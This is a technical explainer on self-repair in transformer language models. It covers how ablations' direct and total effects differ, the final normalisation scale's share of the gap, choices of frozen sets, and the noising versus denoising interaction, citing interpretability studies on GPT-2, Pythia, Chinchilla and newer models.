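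Pinning witnesses reverses the ranking of the name movers and backup name movers on the IOI task. Without witnesses, patching the backups scores 0.74 and patching the name movers scores 0.14, which makes the backups look far more important. With witnesses, the name movers score 1.16 and the backups score 0.60. The name movers' score rises about eightfold because the backups can no longer compensate for them on every draw.

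Scoring every combination of heads is impossible in a large model, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues built JuntaLearner, which learns which sets of heads are worth patching. It gives each head an adjustable weight, draws sets of heads according to these weights, scores each set, and shifts the weights towards heads in high-scoring sets. It starts with large sets to find heads that matter only in combination, then moves to smaller ones to tell the members of a good set apart. In each draw it can freeze none, half or all of the eligible downstream heads. The main experiments never freeze MLP layers, so freezing every eligible head gives the same frozen set that Wang and colleagues used, rather than a full freeze.

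Three scores measure the quality of the resulting circuits in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks. Faithfulness is the performance that remains after patching every head outside the circuit. Kill is the performance lost after patching the circuit. Net is the kill score minus the average damage to other tasks, so it measures how specific the circuit is to its task.

Pinning did not help much. Compared with no pinning, pinning every eligible head lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama, but the estimated drops were about half as large as their uncertainty, so they are weak evidence of harm. On Qwen3, pinning every eligible head raised the net score by 0.7 standard deviations but lowered kill by 1.8 and faithfulness by 2.5. The settings with the best net score on each of the five Qwen3 tasks used pinning. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have many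 backup heads that serve several tasks, though they did not test this. Their default settings for the three models pin nothing, so JuntaLearner's good overall results don't depend on pinning.

This result differs from the clear success on the name movers, probably for two reasons. First, patching a name mover and its backup in the same set already exposes their combined effect, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues note overlaps with what pinning achieves. Second, the scores come from runs in which nothing is pinned. Training with pinned witnesses favours heads that write a lot themselves, such as the name movers, whereas a high kill score requires heads whose loss the rest of the model cannot make up. A frozen set that works well for measuring contributions can be a poor choice for finding the smallest set of heads that disables a behaviour.

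An average over frozen sets is also hard to interpret in terms of routes. The 1.30 above combines a run in which M responds with a run in which B responds, and in both runs the free component may be reacting to a state that no prompt produces. WISE is better suited to ranking components than to measuring a gap.

### Choosing a frozen set

The right frozen set depends on the question, and so does the run to compare it with.

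| Question | What to freeze after ablating the component | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the component itself write towards the answer? | Every later component and the final scale | The clean run |
| How much of the loss does the rest of the model make up? | Every later component and the final scale | The ablated run with nothing frozen |
| How much of the compensation depends on later heads? | Every later head | The ablated run with nothing frozen |
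| How much worse would the model do if certain heads did not respond? | Only those heads | The ablated run with nothing frozen |
| Does compensation depend on heads changing where they attend? | Only the attention patterns of later heads | The ablated run with nothing frozen |
| Which components matter, if the backups are unknown? | Many random sets, averaged | The clean run |

Full freezing should be the default for measuring compensation. It is the only choice that includes every later response in the gap between direct and total effects, and it prevents components from reacting to impossible inputs. Freezing narrower sets is useful afterwards for dividing that gap into parts. Because the parts depend on the order of release, they are worth computing in both directions, by releasing a component from the fully frozen run and by freezing it in the free run. In the running example, these give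 0.80 and 0.56 for B, and the difference of 0.24 measures how much of B's response a later component offsets.

A paper needs to state which heads, MLP layers, normalisation and attention patterns were frozen and which were free, at which positions, and at what values the frozen ones were held. If a paper on an open model leaves this unclear, a reader can compute the unembedding shortcut on a few of its prompts, using the same replacement values, and compare the results with the published direct effects. A match means the published effects come from full freezing, while a consistent difference means that something downstream was free to respond.

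## The final normalisation layer's share of the gap

In the Pythia models, attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so the output of a head in the last layer goes straight to the final normalisation and the unembedding. Rushing and Nanda nevertheless found that ablating such a head often lowers the logit by less than the head's direct effect. The whole gap in these cases comes from the final normalisation's scale, which the model recomputes from the altered residual stream.

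### Why the scale falls

The scale is proportional to the length of the final residual stream (in LayerNorm, the length after subtracting the mean). Let $c$ be the output of the ablated component and $q$ the sum of everything else. The squared length in the clean run is

$$|q + c|^2 = |q|^2 + 2\,q \cdot c + |c|^2$$

Zero ablation leaves only $|q|^2$. The stream therefore gets shorter unless $c$ points against the rest of the stream strongly enough to make the sum of the last two terms negative. Suppose the rest of the stream has length 100, the head's output has length 10, and the cosine similarity between them is 0.15. The full stream then has length 102, so removing the head shrinks the scale by about 2%. Dividing by this smaller scale enlarges every remaining contribution, even though no other component has responded to the ablation.

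Under resample ablation, the replacement output also adds length to the residual stream. If it is as long as the original output, the scale falls only if the original was better aligned with the rest of the stream, which is likely when other components promote the same answer as the head.

### The formula

The symbols $r$, $s$ and $u$ keep their earlier meanings. Let $s'$ be the scale after ablation and $\Delta c$ the change in the head's output. The clean logit is $\ell = u \cdot r / s$, leaving out the constant $b$, which the scale does not affect. If nothing but the scale responds, the logit changes by

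$$\Delta\text{logit} = \frac{u \cdot (r + \Delta c)}{s'} - \frac{u \cdot r}{s}$$

Since $u \cdot r = s\,\ell$, and the direct effect is $DE = u \cdot \Delta c / s$, this becomes the formula that Rushing and Nanda derive:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{s}{s'}\,DE$$

The first term is the amplification of the clean logit, and the second is the direct effect, amplified by the same ratio. Subtracting the direct effect leaves the gap:

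$$\text{gap} = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right)(\ell + DE)$$

If the clean logit is 10, the direct effect is −0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The gap between this change and the direct effect is 0.19, so a 2% change in the scale offsets 38% of the direct effect.

The gap is large because the ratio multiplies the whole remaining logit, which is much bigger than one head's contribution. With the same ratio, a head whose direct effect is only −0.1 would have a gap of 0.198, and ablating it would raise the logit. Rushing and Nanda saw this in a last-layer head of Pythia-160M, where zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even when the head had been promoting that token.

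Apart from the constants in the formula, normalisation multiplies every logit by the same positive number, so it can make the model more confident but cannot put a token back in first place. If the remaining logit is negative, dividing by a smaller scale makes it more negative.

When later components also respond, the normalisation remainder $N$ in the accounting identity is, by the same reasoning, $(s/s' - 1)$ times the ablated score, where the score is computed at the clean scale and without the constant.

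### Neurons that work through the scale

Some neurons affect the output mainly by changing the normalisation scale. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons" in the last MLP layer. These neurons write strongly in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero, which make up roughly a dozen of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small. Writing there barely changes the logits directly, but it lengthens the residual stream, so the final normalisation shrinks all the logits and the model becomes less confident.

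Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its mean and measured the absolute change in the model's loss, once with the final normalisation layer's scale free to change (the total effect) and once with it frozen (the direct effect). The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They differed substantially for six entropy neurons, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. The difference arises because ablating an entropy neuron removes its usual influence on the scale. It is not compensation, since there was hardly any direct loss to offset.

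### The 30% estimate

Rushing and Nanda ablated head 11.2 of Pythia-160M across a million tokens of general text to test how often the scale falls. They kept the 2% of tokens on which the head's direct effect was largest. The scale fell ($s/s' > 1$) on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. This order fits the geometry, because a zero vector adds no length back and the average of many outputs is usually shorter than a single output. For one last-layer head in GPT-2 small, however, all three methods changed the scale by similar amounts.

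Rushing and Nanda then estimated the size of the effect across several models. For each head, again on its top 2% of tokens, they divided the normalisation's contribution to self-repair by the head's clean direct effect, capped each token's result between 0 and 100%, and averaged the results. In many layers the average was around 30%, with large differences between heads. They present the figure as directional, and the capping is a good reason to treat it that way.

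The 30% is a share of the head's direct effect, although parts of the paper describe it as a share of self-repair. For example, if a head has a direct effect of −1 and normalisation accounts for 0.3 of a 0.6 gap, then normalisation offsets 30% of the direct effect but makes up half of the gap.

Baroni and colleagues' 49% discrepancy in GPT-2 small (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%) is a related measurement, made without capping or token selection. The discrepancy was zero in a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without normalisation. Their figure ignores sign, so it measures how much the final scale matters when a head is deleted, but not how much of the change is repair.

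### Normalisation inside earlier layers

GPT-2 small has 25 normalisations, one at the input of each attention and MLP layer and one before the unembedding. The formula covers only the last. If an ablation shortens the residual stream vector in layer 5, every later layer receives a rescaled input, and its output may change. The accounting identity attributes that change to the later head or MLP layer, even when the final scale is frozen.

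These earlier normalisations may matter most for early components. The residual stream's norm grows with depth, so an early head's output is a small part of the final stream but may be a larger part of the input to the next few layers.

The response does not necessarily help the model. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* describes normalisation as zero-sum, in that one component's growth shrinks the contributions of all the others.

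 This 2025 paper holds the scale constant when it computes gradients, because ordinary gradients include the rescaling and so understate a component's importance.

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the rescaling can hurt performance as well as help it. In one experiment, a few selected coordinates were set to zero at the inputs of attention layers, and the local scale was either recomputed or frozen at its value before the deletion. In a 340-million-parameter model, the average score on four benchmarks fell from 28.9% to 4.5% when the scale was recomputed and to 15.2% when it was frozen. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, freezing the scale made three of the four scores worse.

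### Why the published figures differ

Estimates of how much normalisation matters range from about 1% to 49%, but they are percentages of different things.

| Study | Intervention | Scales examined | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Resample one head | Final | Share of the head's direct effect, capped, on its top 2% of tokens | About 30% |
| Baroni and colleagues | Zero one head | Final | Average discrepancy relative to the average effect, ignoring sign | 49% |
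| Gupta and colleagues | Zero several heads on the IOI task | Final | Share of the direct contribution removed | 1–15% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Swap one or two neurons towards the opposite answer | Final | Share of one later neuron's response | At most 4.5% |
| Gong and colleagues | Zero the three name movers | All 25 | Share of the backups' growth that disappears when the scales are frozen | 19% |

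Gupta and colleagues also deleted heads and measured the effect on logits, so their results are the easiest to compare with the 30%. When they removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution from each of six Pythia models, normalisation restored between 0.009 and 0.120 logits. The percentage still depends on the denominator. In the 12-billion-parameter model, normalisation offset 6% of the removed contribution but accounted for 18% of the gap.

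These shares are probably lower than 30% partly because the score is the logit difference between the two names, which was only 4 to 5 in the clean models. A 2% change in the scale therefore adds less than 0.1 to the score, whereas it would add 0.2 to a single token's logit of 10. Gupta and colleagues also averaged before dividing, and did not select tokens on which the heads were unusually active. In GPT-2 XL, the normalisation term never exceeded 0.21 logits, and it turned slightly negative after they ablated more than about 140 heads.

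Ahmad and colleagues asked whether rescaling could explain why a later neuron's contribution changes when they alter an earlier one. If only the final scale changed, from $s$ to $s'$, the later neuron's contribution would be multiplied by $s/s'$. In Qwen2.5-7B, one neuron's contribution on true statements went from −2.86 to +4.08, a reversal of sign that no positive multiplier can produce. The ratio $s/s'$ was 0.89, which predicts a change of +0.315, or 4.5% of the observed 6.94. This was the largest share they found among three neurons in three models, and it occurred at an extreme dose. When they gave the earlier neurons exactly their values from the opposite statement, the share was at most 0.6%.

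This is strong evidence that the final scale does not explain those neurons' responses, but it does not limit the scale's share of the gap. The ratio multiplies only one neuron's contribution in their calculation, but the entire remaining score in the gap. On false statements in Qwen, for example, the ordinary swap gave a ratio of 1.024. That ratio would change the same neuron's contribution by only −0.07, but it accounts for about 0.17 logits of the model's remaining 7.16-logit preference for the right answer.

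The intervention also differs, because a swap replaces one output with another that may be just as long or longer. The stream therefore does not necessarily shrink, and at the extreme dose in Qwen it grew by about 12%. Ahmad and colleagues note this and say that experiments that delete a component still need a control with the scale frozen. They measured only the final scale, so earlier normalisations could still have affected what the later neurons received.

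Gong and colleagues deleted components and froze the scale at every normalisation in GPT-2 small. They measured the growth in a head's ablation effect using squared changes in the logits, weighted by the clean probabilities, so their percentages do not convert into shares of a logit gap.

Freezing the normalisation scales reduced the growth of the known backups from 0.076 to 0.062, so rescaling contributed to the measured growth, but 81% of it remained without it. The average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to −0.030, which means the rescaling had been making unrelated heads look more like backups. Freezing the scales also raised the probability that a randomly chosen backup outranks a randomly chosen other head from 0.941 to 0.983. When the means that LayerNorm subtracts were frozen too, the probability was 0.978.

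### Measuring with the scale frozen and free

A researcher should freeze every later component and measure the ablation's effect twice, once with the final scale frozen and once with it free. In the worked example, the effect is −0.50 with the scale frozen, which is the direct effect, and −0.31 with it free. The difference of 0.19 comes from the scale's response. Any remaining difference between −0.31 and the total effect comes from later heads and MLP layers. Reporting all three numbers lets readers see how much of the gap between the direct and total effects would exist even if no later component responded.

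The scale's response can differ slightly from the remainder $N$ because, in the free run, later components also change the length of the stream.

Neither number isolates the effect of the earlier normalisations. A researcher can test their influence by repeating the free run with every normalisation held at its clean scale, as Gong and colleagues did. They first replayed the saved values in a run without ablation and checked that the logits matched the originals to within 0.001.

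## How large the gap is in language models

The two founding measurements of the gap come from McGrath and colleagues and from Rushing and Nanda. Researchers still use both as reference points, although the models tested date from 2019 to 2023 and are far weaker than current ones. The two studies have different designs in almost every respect.

| | McGrath and colleagues | Rushing and Nanda |
|---|---|---|
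| Models | One 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters, from DeepMind's Chinchilla family | Several sizes of Pythia and GPT-2, and Llama-7B |
| What they ablated | A whole attention or MLP layer, at the last position | A single attention head |
| Text | 1,209 factual prompts | General text from The Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, with up to a million tokens per model |
| Replacement | The layer's output on 15 other prompts | The head's output on unrelated text |
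| Score | Logit of the token the model ranks first | Logit of the token that actually comes next |

### Whole layers on factual prompts

In the Chinchilla study, which used prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", McGrath and colleagues found that a layer's direct effect was larger than its total effect for most prompts and layers. One might expect the total effect to be at least as large, since ablating a layer can also break whatever depends on it. The two effects were also poorly correlated, except in the late layers, where few components remain to respond.

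The response was often concentrated in a few places. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, layer 20 was the only later attention layer that contributed noticeably more, though many later MLP layers also suppressed the answer less. They had chosen this and a few other examples because the ablated layer had a large direct effect, so they then ablated every layer on every prompt.

Early layers had almost no direct effect but a large total effect, so their gap came mostly from further damage downstream rather than compensation. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers. In the last layers, the total effect was almost entirely direct.

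Three often-quoted figures from the study measure different things. For each attention layer, McGrath and colleagues fitted a line across prompts relating the layer's direct effect to the compensatory effect, which is the summed change in what later layers contribute. The line fit best at layer 23, where it accounted for 92% of the variance, the highest of the three figures. The 92% measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss it made up. The line would account for 100% of the variance even if later layers always restored exactly a tenth of the loss.

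The second figure, the slope of that line, does measure the size of the compensation. It was below 1 at every layer past layer 13, so the layers after the ablated one restored less than the ablation removed.

The third figure, about 70%, is the share of the lost logit that later layers restored after ablations of middle layers. This is the figure to compare with a new measurement of the gap. If a middle layer directly adds 2 logits to the top token, ablating it would lower that token's logit by 2 with everything later frozen, but by only about 0.6 when later layers can respond. The restoration comes from both attention layers that contribute more and MLP layers that suppress less, in proportions that change with depth. Attention layers accounted for the larger part of the response after ablations of early layers. At layer 23, nearly all of the response came from MLP layers, so the 92% is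 little evidence that attention layers take over from one another.

The mathematical coupling described earlier also affects the 92%. If the slope at layer 23 is 0.7 and we ignore the final normalisation, the total effect is 0.3 times the direct effect, with the same scatter around the line as before. Because the trend is weaker relative to that scatter, the direct effect would account for only about 68% of the variance in the total effect.

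### Single heads on general text

Rushing and Nanda first averaged each head's effects over a million tokens in Pythia-1B. Many heads were partly repaired, meaning that ablating them lowered the correct token's logit by less than their direct effect. For each head, they then looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, and found repair in many of the later layers of every model they plotted. Heads in the same layer differed widely, and they rejected any simple rule, such as that later components repair 70% of every late head's direct effect.

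Single heads usually have small effects. In many of these models, a direct effect above 1 logit is large, and one near 4 is rare. A gap of 1 logit would therefore be unusual for one head on general text, but not for a whole layer or a group of heads.

Repair also varies a great deal between tokens, which can't be seen from averages. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. On average, the model partly repaired the loss of heads 20.6 and 22.11, but on some tokens it repaired almost none of it, and on others it did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda picked the four heads by hand, so the plots show how much repair can vary but not how common each pattern is.

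For the other two heads, 20.14 and 23.1, the direct effect did not predict the change in the logit at all. Head 20.14 often has a large direct effect, and Rushing and Nanda suggest that later components may repair it almost fully. Full repair would produce a flat cloud of points around zero, but so would repair that is the correct size on average and too large or too small on most individual tokens. The difference matters a great deal for predicting what an ablation will do.

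Head 23.1 probably needs a different explanation. It is in the last of the model's 24 layers, so only the final normalisation can change when the head is removed. That change depends mostly on the size of the remaining logit, which varies from token to token for reasons unrelated to the head. If the head's contribution is small, this variation can easily be much larger.

Rushing and Nanda mention anecdotally that previous-token heads (which copy information from the preceding token) and induction heads (which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text) do not seem to be repaired at all. They did not study downstream breakage or report which layers it occurs in. The evidence that early ablations mainly cause further damage comes from the Chinchilla model.

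### What each design can show

Ablating single heads did not give cleaner results, although Rushing and Nanda had suspected that the poor correlations in the Chinchilla model came from ablating too much at once. Ablating a whole layer still changes what the measurement can detect. It removes every head in the layer together, so one head's response to the loss of another in an earlier layer may never appear separately. Opposing heads in the same layer also partly cancel in the layer's direct effect.

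The choice of text probably matters more. On all the factual prompts, the model has to do a similar thing at the same point, so an average over them measures something fairly specific, such as how the model responds when it loses a layer that recalls facts. That average cannot show whether the model compensates on other tasks. General text is suitable for finding out how widespread compensation is, but because a head may be active on one token and idle on the next hundred, it is unsuitable for producing a single percentage.

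The difference in scored tokens matters less for the factual prompts, because the Chinchilla model's top token is usually the correct one. On general text, the top token and the correct token often differ.

### Retests on other models

Gupta and colleagues made the most detailed later measurements. They ablated the heads that retrieve the correct name in the IOI task, adjusting the ablations so that each of six Pythia models lost roughly the same direct contribution. The table gives their averages in logits over 2,000 prompts, converted to the sign convention used here.

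| Pythia model | Direct effect | Total effect | Gap | Gap as a share of the direct loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | −0.797 | +0.067 | 0.864 | 108% |
| 1B | −0.795 | +0.226 | 1.021 | 128% |
| 1.4B | −0.756 | +0.027 | 0.783 | 104% |
| 2.8B | −0.888 | −0.476 | 0.412 | 46% |
| 6.9B | −0.829 | −0.561 | 0.268 | 32% |
| 12B | −0.851 | −0.581 | 0.270 | 32% |

The three smaller models compensate for slightly more than the full loss, and the two largest for about a third of it. Most of this drop in compensation occurs between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. With only one trained model of each size, it is hard to know whether the drop would occur between the same sizes if the models were retrained.

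The percentages also depend on how much the ablation removes. Gupta and colleagues removed the ten highest-ranked heads from each model, which took away between 1.3 and 3.7 logits. The share restored was about 80% at 410 million parameters and 29% at 12 billion. The smaller model's share probably fell because much of its compensation comes from heads that normally suppress the correct name. These heads compensate by suppressing the name less, and after ten ablations there was almost no suppression left to reduce.

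Compensation also declines with model size when the damage is milder than an ablation. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of the retrieval heads to 4-bit precision, a common way to reduce the computing resources a model needs. The rest of the network compensated for 45% of the lost contribution in the smallest Pythia model and 9% in the largest. In OPT, a model family from Meta, it compensated for 59% at 125 million parameters and 2% at 6.7 billion.

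Size alone cannot explain all of these results. The Chinchilla model and Pythia-6.9B are almost equally large, yet the Chinchilla model made up for about 70% of the drop in output score and Pythia-6.9B for 32%. The studies used different tasks, ablated components and output scores, and no study has changed these one at a time. A figure of 50% in a new model would therefore not be unusual, and a comparison between models means little unless the task, the amount removed and the score all match.

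Gupta and colleagues also found a gap in Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model and the newest in their study. Work on other recent models offers only indirect evidence. Ahmad and colleagues tested four models from 2024, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on true-or-false questions. They weakened the one or two neurons that mattered most, then measured how 81 later directions (single neurons, or fixed patterns that a component can write) responded. Of these, 52 reliably shifted in ways that offset the change and 16 in ways that reinforced it. They chose the directions because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the model. They measured only total effects, so their results show that later parts respond, but not how large the gap is.

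*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) studies mathematical solutions in which a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign. The models include Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-Small-24B (both released in 2025), and two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. Agarwal and colleagues replayed each solution up to the wrong sign and measured how much higher the wrong sign's logit was than the right sign's.

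In Phi-4, the wrong sign typically led by about 18 logits. Ablating the 15 layers with the largest direct contributions to the written sign lowered the lead by only 1.34 logits on determinant problems. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since many layers write the same sign. Redundancy differs from compensation because it doesn't require any layer to change its output when others are removed. If none does, the total effect equals the direct effect and there is no gap, even though the model still writes the wrong sign.

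On integration problems, the same ablation *raised* the lead by 2.23 logits. Redundancy cannot explain this increase, because removing support for the wrong sign can strengthen it only if a later part of the model more than makes up for the loss. The final normalisation might be enough, since with leads this large even a modest fall in the scale it divides by adds a logit or two. The result comes from 40 cases, and identifying which part of the model responded would require a run with the later components frozen.

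The reverse happens in Gemma-3-27B, where a group of heads had no direct contribution to the sign on integration problems, but removing them together lowered the wrong sign's lead by 1.64 logits on the first set of cases and 0.80 on a second. Their effect passes through later MLP layers, so the gap between the direct and total effects is as large as the total effect itself, and none of it is due to compensation.

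Other work measures opposition between layers without deleting anything. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream and finds an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, while layers further apart do not oppose each other on average. If two neighbouring layers add vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means the second cancels a fifth of what the first added. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) reports this result for five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.

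In all ten models tested in *Closed Gates Leak*, the next MLP layer reduced the previous layer's output less than it reduced one that the previous layer had produced at a different token. The opposition therefore does not seem to be specific to what the previous layer has just written, which is a reason for caution about calling it constant erasure. Cosine similarity is also computed over the whole vector, most of which may have nothing to do with the answer, so a value of −0.2 cannot be converted into a gap in logits.

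None of these papers reports the gap for a model released in 2025 or later. Studies of many model families have found that later components respond to changes in earlier ones, but the size of the response is known mainly for older models and a few tasks.

### When ranking by total effect finds the right components

Circuit discovery is the search for the small set of components that a model needs for a task. Many methods ablate components one at a time and keep those with the largest total effects. Compensation shrinks these effects, but a method may still keep the same components.

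Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic because a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large proportional error leaves them at the top. Suppose three heads have direct effects of −2, −0.5 and −0.05, and later components repair 70% of each. The total effects are −0.6, −0.15 and −0.015, in the same order. McGrath and colleagues also note that incomplete compensation leaves some signal for automated searches.

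The argument fails when repair is uneven. If later components repair 95% of the first head's effect and none of the second's, the total effects are −0.1 and −0.5, and the head with the larger direct effect ranks second. The argument also fails when repair is complete. This is most likely on narrow tasks, which circuit discovery nearly always uses. In Pythia-410M, removing the retrieval heads improved the score by 0.067 logits, so a search that tested them as a group would discard them as useless. In Pythia-12B, the same kind of ablation lowered the score by 0.581 logits, so the search would probably keep them.

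*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that 53 components together supply 90% of the predicted token's logit for a typical prediction, but only 13 of them change the prediction when removed individually. A strict test that counts only those 13 would miss the other 40. In one example, only removing an attention channel in layer 1 changed the prediction. That channel fed a unit in layer 10, which fed the unit in layer 11 that promoted the answer most strongly, yet removing either unit left the prediction unchanged. Compensation is one possible reason, but the predicted token may also have a large enough lead that removing a unit lowers its logit without letting another token overtake it.

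Ranking by direct effect has the opposite weakness, because it finds the components that write the answer but misses those that supply them with information. Neither ranking reliably finds a backup that is inactive in the clean run. When Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by single ablations, a known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

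Searches that delete components as they go have a further problem, because each deletion changes how important the remaining components are. Suppose a search in the running example permanently removes any component whose removal lowers the output by less than 1 logit.

| Order of testing | First removal costs | Second removal costs | What the search keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.84 | 0.70 | Neither head |
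| B, then A | 0.14 | 1.40 | A |

If the search tests A first, B and M compensate, so A looks expendable and the search removes it. B then looks expendable too, and removing it leaves the model 1.54 logits worse in total, although each step lowered the result by less than 1. If the search tests B first, it removes B, which then can't compensate when the search tests A, so A stays. Comparing every step with the original clean run, instead of with the previous step, would catch the accumulated loss when A is tested first. It would not show which head had been producing the behavior. To identify that head, the search also needs A's direct effect of −2.

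## Why patching in the two directions gives different answers

In that search, removing A causes a loss of 0.84 logits when B is in place and 1.40 when B has been deleted. Running the model on a different prompt also changes the conditions in which A works, which is why two common patching experiments give different results for the same component.

Resample ablation copies a component's output from a run on an altered prompt into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising. The opposite experiment, denoising, copies the component's clean output into a run on the altered prompt. Noising tests whether the model needs the component's clean output to keep its answer, and denoising tests whether that output is enough to restore the answer. The two experiments can give different scores even though they swap the same two activations.

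### An OR and an AND

In this example, the clean prompt is the sentence about Mary and John, and the altered prompt is the same sentence with three unrelated names. The score is again the logit difference.

In the first of two invented models, head A adds 2 logits for "Mary", and a later head B does the same only if A has not. Either head is enough, so the pair forms an OR. In the second model, A signals that "John" occurs twice but adds no logits for either name. B adds 2 logits for "Mary" only if it receives this signal and finds "Mary" in the prompt, so the two conditions form an AND.

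| Run | OR: A + B | AND: A + B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Clean prompt, A's output from the altered prompt (noising) | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Altered prompt, A's output from the clean prompt (denoising) | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Altered prompt | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

In the OR model, noising A doesn't change the output because B compensates, but denoising A restores all 2 logits. In the AND model, noising A removes the answer, while denoising A has no effect because B has no "Mary" to copy. A researcher who only used noising would therefore discard A in the OR model, and one who only used denoising would discard it in the AND model.

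*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to classify the connections between components. Noising finds all the inputs to an AND, denoising finds all the inputs to an OR, and both find inputs whose effects add. The paper therefore classifies connections found only by noising as AND and those found only by denoising as OR. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) combines noising and denoising in the same way.

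To check the sorting on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing a single OR connection did little, but this was almost guaranteed, because the sorting labels a connection OR only if noising missed it. Removing a second AND connection added almost nothing to the damage from the first, which is stronger evidence for the sorting. The OR connections into a component also came almost exclusively from heads with the same role, as expected of backups, while AND connections usually came from heads with different roles. Unless both searches keep about the same number of connections, the sorting mislabels some additive connections as AND or OR.

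### The four-run formula

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure the disagreement for each component. They treat the change of prompt as the cause and the component as the mediator, and compare four runs:

1. $Y_{\text{clean}}$ is the score on the clean prompt with no intervention.
2. $Y_{\text{noised}}$ is the score on the clean prompt with the component's output taken from the altered prompt.
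3. $Y_{\text{denoised}}$ is the score on the altered prompt with the component's output taken from the clean prompt.
4. $Y_{\text{altered}}$ is the score on the altered prompt with no intervention.

Everything after the component recomputes in the second and third runs. The noising score $N$ and the denoising score $P$ are

$$N = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{noised}} \qquad P = Y_{\text{denoised}} - Y_{\text{altered}}$$

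$N$ is the total effect of resample ablation with its sign reversed. It measures how much the component's clean output is worth when the rest of the model works on the clean prompt, and $P$ measures how much it is worth when the rest works on the altered prompt. The difference between them is the interaction:

$$INT = N - P = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{noised}} - Y_{\text{denoised}} + Y_{\text{altered}}$$

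For the OR, this is 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2, and for the AND it is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +2. A negative interaction means the component adds less to the score when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt, and a positive one means it adds more. Epidemiologists use the same four-term expression, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* calls the mediated interaction.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call $P$ the pure indirect effect because everything that bypasses the component stays at its altered value. Denoising measures only $P$, while noising measures $P$ plus the interaction. The word "pure" can mislead, because $P$ depends on the component's surroundings just as $N$ does. If we swap the labels "clean" and "altered", denoising becomes noising and vice versa, their scores change sign, and the interaction stays the same. Which effect counts as pure therefore depends on the baseline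 we choose.

### When the two directions agree

The interaction is zero if everything after the component is affine, meaning that each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A given change in the component then shifts the score by the same amount, whatever else is in the residual stream. Pearl makes the same point about linear systems, where reversing a change has an equal and opposite effect.

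The running example is affine, so patching A changes the logit by the same amount in both directions. Suppose the altered prompt lowers A from 2 to 0 and everything else from 1 to 0.4. Noising A lowers the logit from 2.54 to 1.70, and denoising A raises it from 1.10 to 1.94. Both changes are 0.84, so the interaction is zero, even though B and M still offset 1.16 of A's 2 logits. The interaction measures how much the component's effect, including any compensation, changes with the prompt that the rest of the model is processing. It does not measure the compensation itself.

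Attention, MLP layers and normalisation are not affine, so the same change in a component can have a large effect in one state and a small one in another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$|INT| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, K$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and $K$ is the greatest curvature of the later computation over the states involved. For example, let the score be $2pq$, where $p$ comes from the component and $q$ from the rest of the model. If both go from 0 to 1, the interaction is 2. If $p$ only reaches 0.5, it is 1, and if both only reach 0.5, it is 0.5. The formula sets an upper limit, so very different prompts allow a large interaction but do not guarantee one.

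In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the patched outputs of six IOI heads step by step from their clean values to their altered ones. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance from the clean value. They also ranked all the heads in several models by each score and compared the rankings.

| Task | Altered prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
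| IOI | The names swap places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | The start year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | The start year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The rankings agree more when the two prompts are more similar. The low correlations may overstate the disagreement, because a rank correlation counts every head equally. Most heads in a large model have almost no effect on a given task, and changing their order lowers the correlation without changing which heads look important.

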